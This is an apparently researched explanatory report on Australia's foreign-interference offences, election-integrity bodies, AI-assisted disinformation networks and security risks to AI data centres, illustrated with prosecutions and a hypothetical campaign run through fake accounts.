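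The evidence that generative AI helps liars dismiss genuine recordings as fake is weaker. Simon, Altay and Mercier found only limited support for it, and thought partisanship and existing trust in the politician mattered more than whether the technology could plausibly have produced a fake. They also pointed out that politicians were calling genuine recordings fake before generative AI. Donald Trump, for instance, questioned the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017.

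A foreign state may be satisfied with making Australians more hostile to each other. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes the work of Robb Willer, who found that AI-written messages reinforced people's existing beliefs and worried that large numbers of them could increase polarisation. Many other things divide Australians, so it would be hard to work out how much a foreign campaign had contributed.

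Warnings about AI can cause some of the same damage as foreign interference. Simon, Altay and Mercier cautioned that excessive warnings may reduce trust in accurate news. If ministers tell Australians that foreign fakes are common and hard to recognise, without identifying them, some people may doubt genuine reports as well.

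## What do Australia's interference laws prohibit, and do they reach AI-run campaigns?

Australian law makes it a crime to secretly influence politics on behalf of a foreign power, whether a person or an AI system writes the material. An AI-run campaign of fake Australian accounts would probably break that law even if it persuaded nobody. But prosecutors would have to prove that a foreign power was behind it, and police would have to catch someone who probably lives overseas. The offences don't cover political lies with no foreign power behind them.

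### The 2018 offences

Parliament added the foreign interference offences to the Criminal Code, the main federal criminal statute, in 2018. Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a law firm, reproduces part of the wording. In the general version of the offence, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the person acted on behalf of a foreign principal or in collaboration with one, or that a foreign principal directed, funded or supervised the conduct
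- the person intended the conduct to influence a political or governmental process, influence how someone exercises an Australian democratic right or duty, support a foreign principal's intelligence activities or prejudice national security, or was reckless about whether it would
- some part of the conduct was covert or deceptive, or involved a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces

A foreign principal is usually a foreign government or a body tied to one, but the term also covers foreign political parties.

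Foreign interference carries a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison if the person intended the result and 15 years if they were reckless, according to Mondaq's *Espionage and foreign interference offences in Australia*. Under the Criminal Code, people are reckless if they know there is a substantial risk and take it without justification. Preparing for or planning foreign interference is a separate offence with a maximum penalty of ten years, according to Greek City Times (2024).

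The Department of Defence's *Summary of offences espionage and foreign interference* (2023) also lists a version of the offence for interference "involving targeted person", which covers someone who tries to influence another person while hiding the foreign connection. A consultant who befriends a mayor and argues for a port deal, but doesn't mention that a foreign government is paying for the advice, could commit this offence without making any threat.

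Interference doesn't have to succeed to be a crime. Jake Blight, who reviews Australia's security laws as Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, said in LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press* that the main offence requires only "any conduct with the intention of influencing". The evidence that covert campaigns rarely change votes is therefore no defence. A contractor could be guilty even if their videos got only four views, although a judge would presumably take the small audience into account at sentencing.

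The offences also cover some conduct usually thought of as espionage. A person can commit "foreign interference" by secretly collecting information to support a foreign principal's intelligence activities, even without trying to change anything in Australia. Four of the first five people charged were in cases of this kind.

### Five people charged in eight years

Di Sanh "Sunny" Duong was the first person convicted. According to the CDPP, the federal prosecution service, he had held positions in Chinese community groups and belonged to the Liberal Party. He involved Alan Tudge, then acting immigration minister, in a donation related to Covid-19. Prosecutors said Duong wanted to influence Tudge in favour of the Chinese Communist Party, and had hidden his links to several party bodies and to China's Ministry of State Security. His lawyers said he was worried about anti-Chinese feeling during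 the pandemic and wanted to promote goodwill towards his community.

A jury convicted Duong in December 2023 of preparing for or planning foreign interference. In February 2024 the judge sentenced him to two years and nine months in prison, with release after 12 months.

The second conviction, in March 2026, was of Alexander Csergo, a Sydney business consultant. He was working in Shanghai in 2021 when a woman who called herself Evelyn contacted him on LinkedIn and said she was from a Chinese think tank. Newsday (2026) reported that he gave her and a man called Ken handwritten reports on defence, politics and mining for cash. His lawyers said he had used publicly available information. He also lied to the pair about interviewing people, including the former prime minister Kevin Rudd.

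The jury still found him guilty of reckless foreign interference. A Sydney court sentenced him in September to more than three years in prison, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). His case shows that a person can commit the offence with information that is neither secret nor true.

The other three defendants are Chinese nationals in Canberra. The Australian Federal Police (2025) alleged that a Chinese public security bureau told one of them, a permanent resident of Australia, to covertly gather information about the local branch of Guan Yin Citta, a Buddhist association that China has banned. Police charged the other two in February 2026 and said all three had worked together. Shepparton News reported that all three were on bail and that the first person charged had pleaded not guilty. The Australian Federal Police (2026) described the February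 defendants as the fourth and fifth people charged with foreign interference since 2018.

These cases are a poor guide to how a court would treat an anonymous online campaign. Police were able to arrest all five defendants in Australia, and each allegation involved personal dealings with officials, suspected spies or a religious group. None of the published accounts mentions AI.

The cases were also slow. Police searched Duong's home in October 2020, more than three years before the verdict, and Csergo was convicted about three years after his arrest. A federal parliament lasts at most three years, so a prosecution that began during one election campaign might not finish until the next.

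### An invented campaign

Suppose a foreign ministry pays a marketing contractor in another country $50,000 to damage a candidate in a marginal Australian seat. Six weeks before the election, the contractor creates 300 accounts for invented Australians. He tells a group of AI agents to turn local voters against the candidate, and they write posts and answer comments without further instructions. Priya, who lives in the electorate, believes a post claiming that the candidate plans to close the local hospital and shares it with a neighbourhood group.

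| What prosecutors must prove | The contractor | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a foreign principal | Yes, because the ministry pays him | No, because she is acting for herself |
| An intended or reckless result | Yes, because he wants to influence votes | Perhaps, but wanting to influence votes is lawful |
| Covert, deceptive or threatening conduct | Yes, because he invented the Australians | No, because she posts in her own name |

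On these facts, the contractor has committed the 20-year offence, even though he used AI agents and never read the hospital story. The agents aren't legal persons and can't be defendants, but he set their goal and gave them the false identities.

The case is harder if he gave the agents a vaguer goal. Suppose he told them only to build a large Australian audience for the ministry's later use, and they began attacking the candidate because this attracted followers. Prosecutors might then have to prove that he knew there was a substantial risk of the accounts influencing the election. Messages about the posts would help to prove that, but he may have none if he no longer employs people to check the posts.

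Proving the foreign link would probably be the biggest obstacle. Investigators might trace the accounts to the contractor's office, but they would still need evidence of the ministry's involvement, such as a payment, a contract or a witness. The ministry could have paid through a company with no obvious connection to it. That makes little legal difference, since the offence covers people acting for a foreign principal through someone else, but prosecutors would have to prove the connection through each extra intermediary.

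If the contractor were not acting for a ministry and only wanted advertising money, the offences would not cover him, just as they apparently do not cover the Sri Lankan and Vietnamese clickbait pages.

In RUSI's *Australia’s Democratic Coordination in an Age of Foreign Interference*, Eliza Lockhart points out that people can also make domestic disinformation look foreign by using overseas AI platforms. The use of a Chinese model might give investigators a lead, but wouldn't prove that Beijing was involved.

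Criminal courts also require more certainty than intelligence agencies do. Burgess could tell an audience that Moscow had "likely" instructed a group of influencers, but prosecutors would have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. ASIO may have better evidence than it can safely reveal in a trial, such as an intercepted conversation or an account from an informant inside the ministry.

Because the contractor is abroad, he would be harder to arrest than to charge. The Criminal Code treats someone who sends a message from abroad to Australia as acting partly in Australia, so an Australian court would probably have jurisdiction over posts aimed at Australian voters. But police would have to wait for the contractor to travel to Australia or persuade another country to extradite him, and a government that had commissioned the campaign would be very unlikely to hand him over. Charging him could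 still restrict his travel and put some of the evidence on the public record.

Priya has committed no foreign interference offence, because she did not know the ministry existed. Her position would be different if one of the fake Australians had offered her $500 a week to share its posts, asked her to keep the money secret and mentioned a sponsor at an embassy. If she had realised there was a substantial risk that a foreign government was paying her and shared the posts anyway, prosecutors could make a case against her much like the one against Csergo. Police may therefore have nobody to arrest when a campaign uses only invented Australians instead of recruiting willing real ones.

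### The public register and the donation rules

Australia also regulates open foreign influence through the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, which began in December 2018. People must join a public register if they do certain work for a foreign principal, such as lobbying, publishing material or distributing money, in order to influence Australian politics or government. LawFuel's *Committee Recommends Substantiasl Reform to Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* explains that foreign principals include foreign governments, political parties, and related organisations and individuals.

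An Australian can legally lobby ministers for a foreign state-owned company if they declare it, so registration isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Failing to register carries a penalty of up to five years in prison, according to SBS's *Foreign influence list registrations flop*. It reported that only nine people and organisations had registered by the end of a three-month grace period. They included the former Liberal minister Brendan Nelson, who had declared his place on an advisory board at Thales Australia, a defence company.

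The scheme has worked badly. Parliament of Australia's *Committee comment* records that in March 2024 a parliamentary committee found an "abject failure of enforcement" and agreed that journalists and parliamentary inquiries had revealed more about foreign influence than the register had. The Conversation's *Abject failure* adds that few people visit the register's website and that most Australians have probably never heard of it.

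The government accepted that the scheme had failed and promised a substantial overhaul, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report*. The government gave the department $2.1 million to work on this, and agreed that the head of the department should be able to register people who refuse to register themselves and to publish information about them.

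That power could be useful against the invented contractor because the department could name him without waiting for an arrest or conviction. It would still need good evidence of the ministry's role, and it would have to invite him to respond before registering him. Under the current rules he could also be guilty of failing to register, but another five years in prison is unlikely to deter someone already willing to risk 20. The scheme is designed for people who operate openly and might forget or avoid the paperwork.

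Another promised change would protect people like Priya. The government agreed to limit "on behalf of" to people who knew, or should reasonably have known, that their activities would benefit the foreign principal. In a 2021 case brought by LibertyWorks, a libertarian group, several High Court judges raised concerns about how broad the phrase was, but the court upheld the part of the scheme that the group had challenged.

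Since 2019, electoral law has generally barred parties and candidates from accepting $1,000 or more from a foreign donor. This ban does not directly affect the invented campaign, because the ministry gives the favoured candidate nothing and the candidate may not know the campaign exists.

A 2022 amendment applies more directly, because it bars foreign campaigners from spending $1,000 or more on Australian electoral matters in a financial year. The invented contractor's $50,000 is well over the limit. But AI weakens any rule based on the amount spent. If an unchecked post costs a tenth of a cent to generate, $1,000 pays for a million. Accounts and advertising would add to the cost, but a small foreign campaign could now produce a lot of material without reaching the limit, which Parliament set before ChatGPT was released.

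### What happened in July 2026?

*Australian government plans harsher foreign interference laws* (World Socialist Web Site, 27 July 2026) reported that the government was preparing to carry out proposals for stronger laws. The site belongs to a Trotskyist organisation that opposes the laws, and the headline overstated what the government had done. The proposals came from Blight, whose office is independent. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, had presented his report to Parliament four days earlier, and her spokesperson promised only that the government would "carefully consider" it.

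When LSJ Online interviewed Blight after the report's release, he was still hoping the government would respond before his term ended in November. His recommendations were therefore still advice, with no bill to carry them out.

The government introduced a foreign relations bill that month, but it amended a different law, the scheme for checking agreements that state governments, councils and public universities make with foreign bodies (Minister for Foreign Affairs, *Strengthening and streamlining Australia’s Foreign Arrangements framework*, 2026). Parliament passed the bill on 20 August (Minister for Foreign Affairs, *Stronger safeguards for Foreign Arrangements*, 2026). It might affect a university's research partnership with a foreign government, but not a network of fake accounts.

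Blight made 20 recommendations, some of which would narrow the law. INSLM's *Espionage, Foreign Interference and Related Offences* (2026), his office's summary of the report, says most of the offences are still necessary but parts of the law are too complex, too broad or redundant. The recommendations in the summary concern old and new forms of foreign pressure, and none is specifically about AI.

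His main addition would be a specific offence for coerced repatriation, a practice Burgess had warned about. He told LSJ Online that existing trafficking law doesn't fit because it was designed for cases where somebody else arranges the journey. People pressured by a foreign government to leave Australia often book their own flights. The new offence would apply whether an official made the threats by phone or an AI system sent thousands of them, though the official might still be overseas.

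Blight would also raise the maximum penalty for any serious federal crime committed for a foreign principal, with people who sell "crime as a service" to foreign governments in mind. A hacker who broke into a party's computers for a foreign ministry could then face a longer sentence than one with no foreign backer. This might help with an AI-assisted campaign that included hacking or another serious federal crime, but making up a story about a hospital isn't normally a federal crime in itself.

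Some submissions asked Blight to leave the foreign element out of the new offence so that prosecutors could prove it more easily. He refused, saying, "The fact they're hard to prove isn't a problem." He had a good reason, since without that element the higher penalty would apply to criminals with no connection to a foreign government. Prosecutors would therefore still have to prove a foreign element, as they do for the existing offences.

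Blight's proposal to repeal the offence of preparing for foreign interference is the most awkward for prosecutors, because they used that offence against Duong. He described Duong's conduct as "preparing to prepare", and thought that arranging a photo opportunity with a minister who might become more important was too far from any harm. The government argued the opposite in its explanatory memorandum for the 2018 bill, saying the new preparatory offences let police step in before anyone does harm.

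Repeal would probably make little difference to the invented campaign. Creating 300 false identities is already deceptive conduct, and the contractor intends it to lead to votes against the candidate. Police could arguably charge him with the main offence before the agents published any posts. Repeal would matter more if he had only asked for price quotes and written a plan, and a campaign may have got no further than that when investigators find it.

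### Who else could the law catch?

Civil liberties critics object that the offences are broad enough to cover legitimate political work. The World Socialist Web Site argues that "collaboration" is undefined and could include sharing information or coordinating a campaign with people overseas. On that reading, opponents of an Australian military operation could be at risk for contacting a political party in the country concerned.

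In an example from Asia Pacific Report, a researcher at a foreign public university runs an anonymous survey of Australians, intending to use the results to argue for changes to electoral law. The university may count as a foreign principal, and the anonymity may make the research "covert". If so, even writing a first draft could count as preparation for foreign interference.

The researcher and the campaigner seem unlikely to be prosecuted, but people in diaspora communities may have more reason to worry. An Australian might belong to an opposition party in another country and campaign in Australia for sanctions against that country's government. She might use a false name to protect her relatives, and AI to translate the party's posts. Her party is a foreign principal, she wants to change Australian policy, and part of what she does is covert. On a literal reading, she could be committing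 a crime under a law meant to protect people like her from intimidation.

Blight confirmed that the meaning of "covert" remains unclear. Lawyers disagree about whether it means sinister or merely secretive, and he warned that businesses often keep their dealings secret for ordinary commercial reasons. This uncertainty matters much more to the academic and the activist than to the hypothetical contractor. It would not help the contractor, who used deception by pretending to be 300 Australians, however "covert" is defined.

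The government has answered that the offences target hidden or threatening conduct on a foreign power's behalf and do not cover open persuasion. The attorney-general must also consent to a prosecution. Taylor (2025), a member of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank in Canberra, argued in the submission *INSLM review of Australia’s espionage, foreign interference, sabotage and theft* that the critics' fears had not come true.

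The small number of defendants, five in almost eight years, gives that argument some support, and police have not used the law to round up protesters. But the figures don't count people who abandon a project for fear of prosecution. Blight said small news outlets were already avoiding national security stories because they couldn't take on the legal risk, though he was mainly discussing the espionage offences. He also recommended, in INSLM's *Call for stronger laws on transnational repression*, making it clear that ordinary journalistic confidentiality is not foreign interference.

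### Lies with no proven foreign sponsor

On 24 November 2024, exactly two years before Wong's speech, the government abandoned a bill that could have applied to an AI campaign without proof of a foreign link. Rowland, then the communications minister, said it could not pass the Senate. The bill would have let the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the media regulator, enforce rules on how online platforms dealt with misinformation and disinformation. It covered false or misleading material likely to cause serious harm, including harm to an election's integrity.

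The bill focused on what platforms did about such material. It would have let the regulator question a platform about a network of fake accounts while police were still trying to find out who ran it. Critics feared that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid penalties, and that officials would gain too much power to decide what counted as false. The Coalition, the Greens and several independent senators opposed it for different reasons.

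The bill would also have missed some foreign interference. A network of fake Australian accounts that posted only opinions, or accurate stories chosen to make people angry, would have given the regulator little false material to act on. The interference offences do cover such a campaign if a foreign power is behind it, so the offences and the bill have different gaps. Since the bill's defeat, the main industry-wide rules on misinformation have been those in a voluntary code from 2021. The government has since planned other duties for technology companies, including a digital duty of care.

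Lying about a policy in a federal political advertisement was also generally legal at the May 2025 election. The government introduced a truth in political advertising bill in November 2024, but Parliament hadn't passed it when Albanese called the election, and it lapsed. South Australia has banned inaccurate and misleading election advertising since 1985, and the Australian Capital Territory adopted a ban more recently. Those bans apply only to state and territory elections, so they wouldn't stop the hospital story in a federal election.

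Federal electoral law prohibits misleading people about how to cast their votes. In 1981 the High Court interpreted an earlier version of that rule narrowly, deciding that it covered the act of voting and not people's reasons for choosing a candidate. The electoral commissioner's hypothetical deepfake, which gives false ballot instructions, would probably break the rule, but a deepfake of a minister announcing plans to close a hospital probably wouldn't.

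Australia also had no general federal ban on election deepfakes when it voted in 2025. Parliament had made it a crime in 2024 to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, but that law doesn't cover a fake video of a politician giving a speech. Electoral advertising has to state who authorised it, a rule that a foreign operator posing as an ordinary Australian is unlikely to follow. The politician in the video could sue for defamation, but would first have to find out who made it.

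## Who detects foreign interference, and how does the public find out?

ASIO and the federal police are mainly responsible for detecting foreign interference in Australia, but journalists, researchers and technology companies have exposed most of the known online campaigns. During a federal election, a board of officials can warn the public, but its published guidelines set no fixed threshold for a warning and no deadline for deciding whether to issue one. Official findings tend to come out months after the event, while an AI-assisted network can publish thousands of posts in a day.

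### Who does what

Six bodies do most of the work, and all of them were still doing it in 2026.

| Body | Main job | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|
| ASIO | Gathering intelligence on foreign powers and the people who work for them | Gave its annual threat assessment in June 2026 |
| AFP | Investigating crimes | Charged two more people with foreign interference in February 2026 |
| Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce | Joining up ASIO and AFP operations | Still leads operations, according to Home Affairs |
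| Department of Home Affairs | Policy and coordination | Still houses the national coordinator |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Electronic intelligence and cyber security | Warned about AI and hacking in October 2026 |
| Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce | Advising the electoral commissioner on threats to federal elections | Advised on a by-election in June 2026 |

ASIO and the AFP need each other because some intelligence can't be used as evidence in court. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates policy, advises sectors at risk, and offers migrant communities information in 23 languages.

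The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce is a forum for its member agencies to share information and gives them no new powers. The *EIAT Terms of Reference* (2025) lists eight members, including AUSTRAC, which tracks suspicious payments. A board of 15 senior officials from 12 agencies, chaired by a deputy electoral commissioner, oversees the taskforce.

Under the terms, a foreigner's attempt to affect an election counts as interference if it is deceptive, clandestine or coercive, but an Australian's counts only if it is illegal. An invented story about a hospital closure could therefore be interference if it came from a foreign contractor, but usually not if it came from a local party volunteer. Officials may not know whether a foreigner or an Australian is behind an anonymous account.

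### One campaign, from first report to protest

Suppose again that a foreign ministry pays an overseas contractor to run 300 fake Australian accounts, and his AI agents invent the hospital story six weeks before an election. A nurse at the hospital sees the post and knows it is false.

She could report it to Facebook, the electoral commission or the National Security Hotline. The Department of Home Affairs says the hotline passes reports to police and security agencies. But one false post about a hospital doesn't look much like foreign interference, so her report might lead to nothing until somebody noticed the other 299 accounts.

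Facebook is better placed to notice fake accounts because it can see whether accounts share devices or log in from the same place. AAP's *China-based network pushed for Aust Sikh protests* describes how Facebook's owner, Meta, removed a network of fake and hacked accounts that posed as Sikhs. The network had apparently invented an activist movement, "Operation K", which called for protests in Australia and New Zealand. Meta found the network before it had built a real audience, and published the case itself. Albert Zhang, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought the Chinese government was likely behind it.

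The electoral taskforce refers reports to whichever agency can act, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's website. If the hospital story reached the taskforce, ASIO might look for a foreign sponsor while the AFP considered whether anyone had committed a crime. AUSTRAC could look for the ministry's payment, but the ministry and the contractor are both overseas, so the money may never pass through an Australian bank.

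The electoral commission can ask Facebook to remove the posts, but Facebook would normally make the decision. Jeff Pope, now the electoral commissioner, described these referral arrangements in AICD's *Confidence vote* in 2022. The commission has a firmer legal basis when a post is an unauthorised advertisement or misleads people about how to vote, and the hospital story may be neither. The eSafety Commissioner can order platforms to remove serious abuse, which might help the candidate if the agents started abusing her, but this power wouldn't cover an ordinary political lie. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce (2021) noted in an internal paper on such scenarios that victims of some kinds of disinformation could take legal action, but that stopping the spread might be more urgent during a campaign.

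Police and prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges, but nobody is likely to be in court before polling day.

Protesting to the foreign government is a political decision. Australia has a framework for publicly naming states that interfere, similar to the one it uses for cyberattacks. According to the Lowy Institute, officials establish who was responsible before the government chooses a diplomatic, political or operational response. The government may name the culprit publicly, complain privately or say nothing. Clare O'Neil, who commissioned the framework as home affairs minister, told reporters she would call out interference "when it is in the national interest to do so", according to SBS. The foreign country's ambassador could therefore receive a private complaint about the hospital story without voters hearing of it.

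### When would officials warn voters?

The rules for public warnings are in the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Communication Protocol* (2025). They have a section headed "Threshold for communication", but it is really a list of 11 considerations for the board to weigh case by case, and none is decisive. They include:

- how severe the incident is, and whether it could affect the result or people's confidence in it
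- how confident officials are in their information and about who is responsible
- whether a statement could affect a criminal investigation or court case
- the national interest, including foreign policy

A true threshold would, for example, require the board to issue a warning once a deepfake had reached 100,000 voters. It would be easier to hold officials to such a rule, but the rule would also be easier to exploit. An operator could keep each fake just below the limit, or push one over it to get publicity from a government warning.

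The board can speak publicly before it knows who is behind a campaign, because attribution is only one of the considerations. It could, for example, announce that 300 accounts posing as local residents were fake before identifying who ran them. But if the accounts turned out to belong to an Australian campaigner who had broken no law, officials would have intervened in a domestic political argument a few weeks before a vote.

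The protocol acknowledges this danger and the opposite one, that officials could appear to influence an election by staying silent, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. If board members can't agree, they can pass the decision to the heads of their agencies.

The board can also brief a candidate or party privately, or leave an announcement to one agency. Ministers can still make their own announcements, but during a campaign most of them are candidates. A minister who warned voters about a fake that hurt the government would look self-interested even if the warning was accurate.

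It is unclear how fast the board could act. Its members normally get their papers at least a week before a meeting, which is a long time in a five-week campaign. The protocol lets officials skip parts of the usual procedures when an issue is moving quickly, so the board could presumably meet much sooner. Under the 2025 terms, eight of the 15 members, including the chair, would be enough to make a decision.

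In one example from the 2025 election, the taskforce responded publicly to media reports of foreign interference in campaigning linked to a community association. It said it had "no information to indicate" that the activities were foreign interference. The version of the statement on the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce* (2025) page is dated 22 May, 19 days after the vote, though some of its advice to voters reads as if officials wrote it before polling day.

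### What the police told Parliament

In the AFP's October 2026 submission to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Ian McCartney warned that AI would probably blur the line between state, criminal and wider influence activity, and called for stronger means of attribution. The government had agreed to set up the committee in August at the opposition's urging, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026).

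The blurring matters because Australia divides the work according to who is responsible for the material. The hospital story is a matter for ASIO if a foreign state is behind it, and for the police if someone has committed a crime. If a clickbait business wrote it just for advertising money, it may be a matter for neither. But the agencies have to decide how much effort to put in before they know who is behind it. Information Age reported that McCartney listed prioritisation, resourcing, privacy and the reliability of evidence among the challenges.

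McCartney also expected AI to help investigators detect threats and analyse large amounts of material. Software could, for instance, compare thousands of posts and group the 300 fake accounts together. Using that grouping as evidence in a prosecution would be harder, since a court would want to know how reliably the software identified the accounts.

What is known about physical attacks supports McCartney's point, although the Australian Federal Police (AFP) has an obvious interest in telling Parliament that it needs stronger capabilities. Its commissioner has said that states increasingly use existing criminal connections to carry out interference, sabotage and terrorism, and that spies, criminals and terrorists share suppliers. Online, one business could similarly sell fake accounts to both an advertiser and an intelligence service. Police could then find the seller and still not know which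 customer had ordered the hospital story.

The committee had little time to examine any of this, because its final report was out by 25 November, the day after Wong's speech. By then, Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* was collecting the technology industry's reactions to the report.

### Is Australia's system a model?

In an August 2026 commentary for RUSI, Eliza Lockhart argued that Britain's planned election laws would not be enough without institutions that share information quickly, and cited Australia's electoral taskforce as an example. Foreign interference rarely looks like a purely electoral problem. Tracing a donation may require financial intelligence, finding the source of a disinformation campaign may require spies, and blaming a state has diplomatic consequences. The taskforce brings together agencies with the relevant expertise without merging them into what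 Lockhart calls a "super regulator".

Lockhart also praises the taskforce's ability to adapt. After it was set up in 2018, it brought in AUSTRAC's financial expertise and the foreign affairs department's knowledge of diplomacy. Officials originally activated it only for federal elections, but it now works all year and can help with state and local elections too.

Earlier research supports Lockhart on the need for year-round work. *Foreign interference and Australian electoral security in the digital era* found that Australia's paper-based voting was relatively safe from hackers and that the system's main weakness was the time between elections, when foreign actors can use disinformation to distort public debate.

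But the taskforce deals only with threats to the integrity of federal elections, by-elections and referendums. No federal election was under way in September 2026, when a Vietnamese-run page published its invented Senate exchange about Penny Wong. The story might have damaged her reputation for years, but it is unclear whether it fell within the taskforce's remit.

Tom Rogers, a former electoral commissioner, is less satisfied than Lockhart. In *AI, digital literacy and the future of democracy* (Rogers, 2025), he judged that Australia's current efforts "fall short" and called for stronger, more explicit national coordination. The two views are partly compatible, because Rogers was writing about security threats in general and Lockhart mainly about elections. Australia could have a good electoral taskforce and still handle other threats badly.

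### How much do officials disclose?

The taskforce says so little that outsiders have difficulty judging its performance. In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Taskforce provides assurance on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026), Pope called the taskforce "Australia's leading capability" for responding to electoral challenges. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce's *EIAT Board advice to the Electoral Commissioner on the 2026 Farrer by-election* (2026) gives the assurance in one sentence, stating that agencies found no interference that "compromised the delivery" of the by-election and would undermine confidence in the result.

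That wording leaves open the possibility that agencies found attempts that failed. Readers can easily miss this kind of qualification. AAP's *Poisoned chatbots, foreign actors could taint election* summarised the taskforce's conclusion about the 2025 federal election as "no foreign interference was identified". The taskforce also writes a classified review of lessons learned after each federal election.

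Canada has been more open. Five months after its April 2025 election, the government published a report on its panel for election incidents. BNN Bloomberg's *'Instances' of foreign election interference observed, but didn't impact 2025 vote* (2025) described that report and another released the same day. According to the two reports, officials had detected foreign attempts to undermine the vote, but Canadians had still voted freely and fairly. This is more useful to voters than Australia's single sentence because it distinguishes attempts to interfere from their effects.

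Critics have also objected to the government's reluctance to name the states responsible. After Home Affairs published an analysis of foreign interference in January 2025, Open Forum's *Naming names* complained that Australia had used its attribution framework only once, against Iran, and had stayed silent about China and Russia. Australia blamed Iran again that August, this time for the arson attacks.

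Officials have good reasons for some of this silence. A public statement could reveal an informant, ruin an investigation, unfairly accuse someone or draw attention to a failed influence operation. Pravda Australia had almost no readers in April 2025, and an official warning would have brought it some. These reasons are much stronger during an election campaign than months afterwards, when officials could describe the attempts they had found without identifying their sources. Canada did this, and Australia probably could too.

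### Months against minutes

The Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral communications escalation scenarios* (2021), an internal paper later released under freedom of information law, says that detection and attribution took a lot of time and resources, while "offensive disinformation strategies are cheap and agile". The paper was written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so AI has widened an existing gap.

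The known cases give a rough idea of how wide it is.

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Vietnamese-run sports pages start, and Meta removes 13 of them | About nine months |
| Pravda Australia starts, and the ABC reports on it | About six months |
| Australians vote in 2025, and the taskforce issues its advice | 59 days |
| Arsonists attack a Melbourne synagogue, and Australia blames Iran | More than eight months |
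| Police search Sunny Duong's home, and a jury convicts him | More than three years |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show how quickly agencies detect interference. The taskforce, for instance, always planned to give its advice after the official return of the results, though it could have issued a warning earlier if it had found a serious threat. ASIO may have known about some of these cases long before the public did.

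The Vietnamese pages are the most useful comparison for an AI-assisted campaign. They began in mid-2025 as sports pages with names like "Swimming Secrets", and several later switched to Australian politics. The Star reported that Meta removed 13 of them in March 2026, after Agence France-Presse asked about them. In October, Elmas reported that a Vietnamese-run network was still creating pages aimed at Australians.

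The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, found one such network of 340 Facebook pages, run mainly from Vietnam and aimed at several countries, that had published 355,296 posts since 2025. On their busiest day, 4 May 2026, the pages published 3,919 posts, or about one every 22 seconds. They probably averaged between 500 and 700 posts a day, depending on when the count ended. At that rate, they would publish around 20,000 posts during a five-week election campaign. The pages also reused the same invented stories for different politicians, so their operators could quickly replace a removed post.

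Officials could issue a single warning about the whole network instead of examining 20,000 posts one at a time. Collecting enough evidence to name a sponsor could easily take longer than the campaign, but showing that the pages weren't run by Australians might take only a few hours, because Facebook often displays the country where a page's managers are based.

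## Why do officials say AI data centres could be targets of interference?

Data centres hold information and technology that a foreign state might want to copy, control or switch off, and Australia is trying to attract more of them. Shortly before Penny Wong's speech, news outlets reported warnings from Mike Burgess and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, that foreign states could target these sites. Burgess's main example was a state secretly investing in a data centre. The reports don't mention any case of this in Australia.

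### What Burgess and Burke said

In an interview published on Sunday 22 November 2026, Burgess told The Age that data centres and AI could expose Australia to foreign interference and malicious state actors, according to The Star's *Australia spy chief warns of data centre, AI risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) quoted him calling data centres "equal hype, opportunity, and threat".

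The Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani reported in *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif* that Burgess was worried about data centres whose real owners or funders are unclear. In his scenario, a foreign state could secretly invest in a project to gain control of it, then get physical or remote access to the technology and information inside. This account came through Russian state media, so it needs some caution, but it fits 葉's summary, in which Burgess warned that hostile states might covertly seek control of local AI infrastructure.

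葉 quoted a broader warning from Burke, in Chinese translation, that once a country has this technical capability at home, it becomes a target for those who want to interfere. 葉's article appeared on 23 November and doesn't give the date or place of Burke's remarks.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, responded to Burgess's comments on ABC television on 22 November. He said foreign activity of this kind was "in a sense" not new, but that building data centres created "a new vector, a new avenue for foreign actors".

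Several news reports linked the warning to Wong's speech two days later, but there is no sign that she gave the warning herself. The closest she came in Information Age's report of the speech was listing "investment flows" among things that had become weapons.

### Five different threats

People now use "interference" loosely for several things that could happen to a data centre, some of which are more accurately called espionage or sabotage.

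| Threat | Who described it | What it would be | Public evidence in Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ownership or control | Burgess, as a hypothetical | Interference, and possibly a step towards espionage or sabotage | No known case |
| Recruited insiders | Neither Burgess nor Burke, in the reported remarks on data centres | Depends on what the insider does | No known case at a data centre |
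| Theft of models or data | Burgess, who spoke of access to technology and information | Espionage | Thefts from other kinds of company |
| Sabotage | Burgess in June 2026, about infrastructure in general | Sabotage | Hackers inside one unnamed infrastructure provider |
| Covert campaigns for or against construction | The opposition's James Paterson, about campaigns against it | Interference | No known case |

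A foreign intelligence service could hide its stake in an Australian data centre developer behind several intermediaries. It might put money into an investment fund in a third country, and the fund might buy a large share of the developer. The fund could then push the developer to hire a particular maintenance company, whose technicians would have keys to the data centre. The developer's managers might never learn where the money came from.

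Whoever controls a data centre's site may control the power, the cooling and the doors, which would make sabotage easier and might help with theft. Owning the building wouldn't necessarily let a foreign intelligence service read what is on the computers, though. Zerra DC, a developer, wants to build a data centre in regional Queensland with Anthropic as its main long-term tenant, and a tenant like that would normally control its own machines and encrypt its data.

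Secret investment of this kind would probably count as foreign interference even if its ultimate purpose was spying. It would be covert, a foreign power would direct it, and it would harm Australia's interests.

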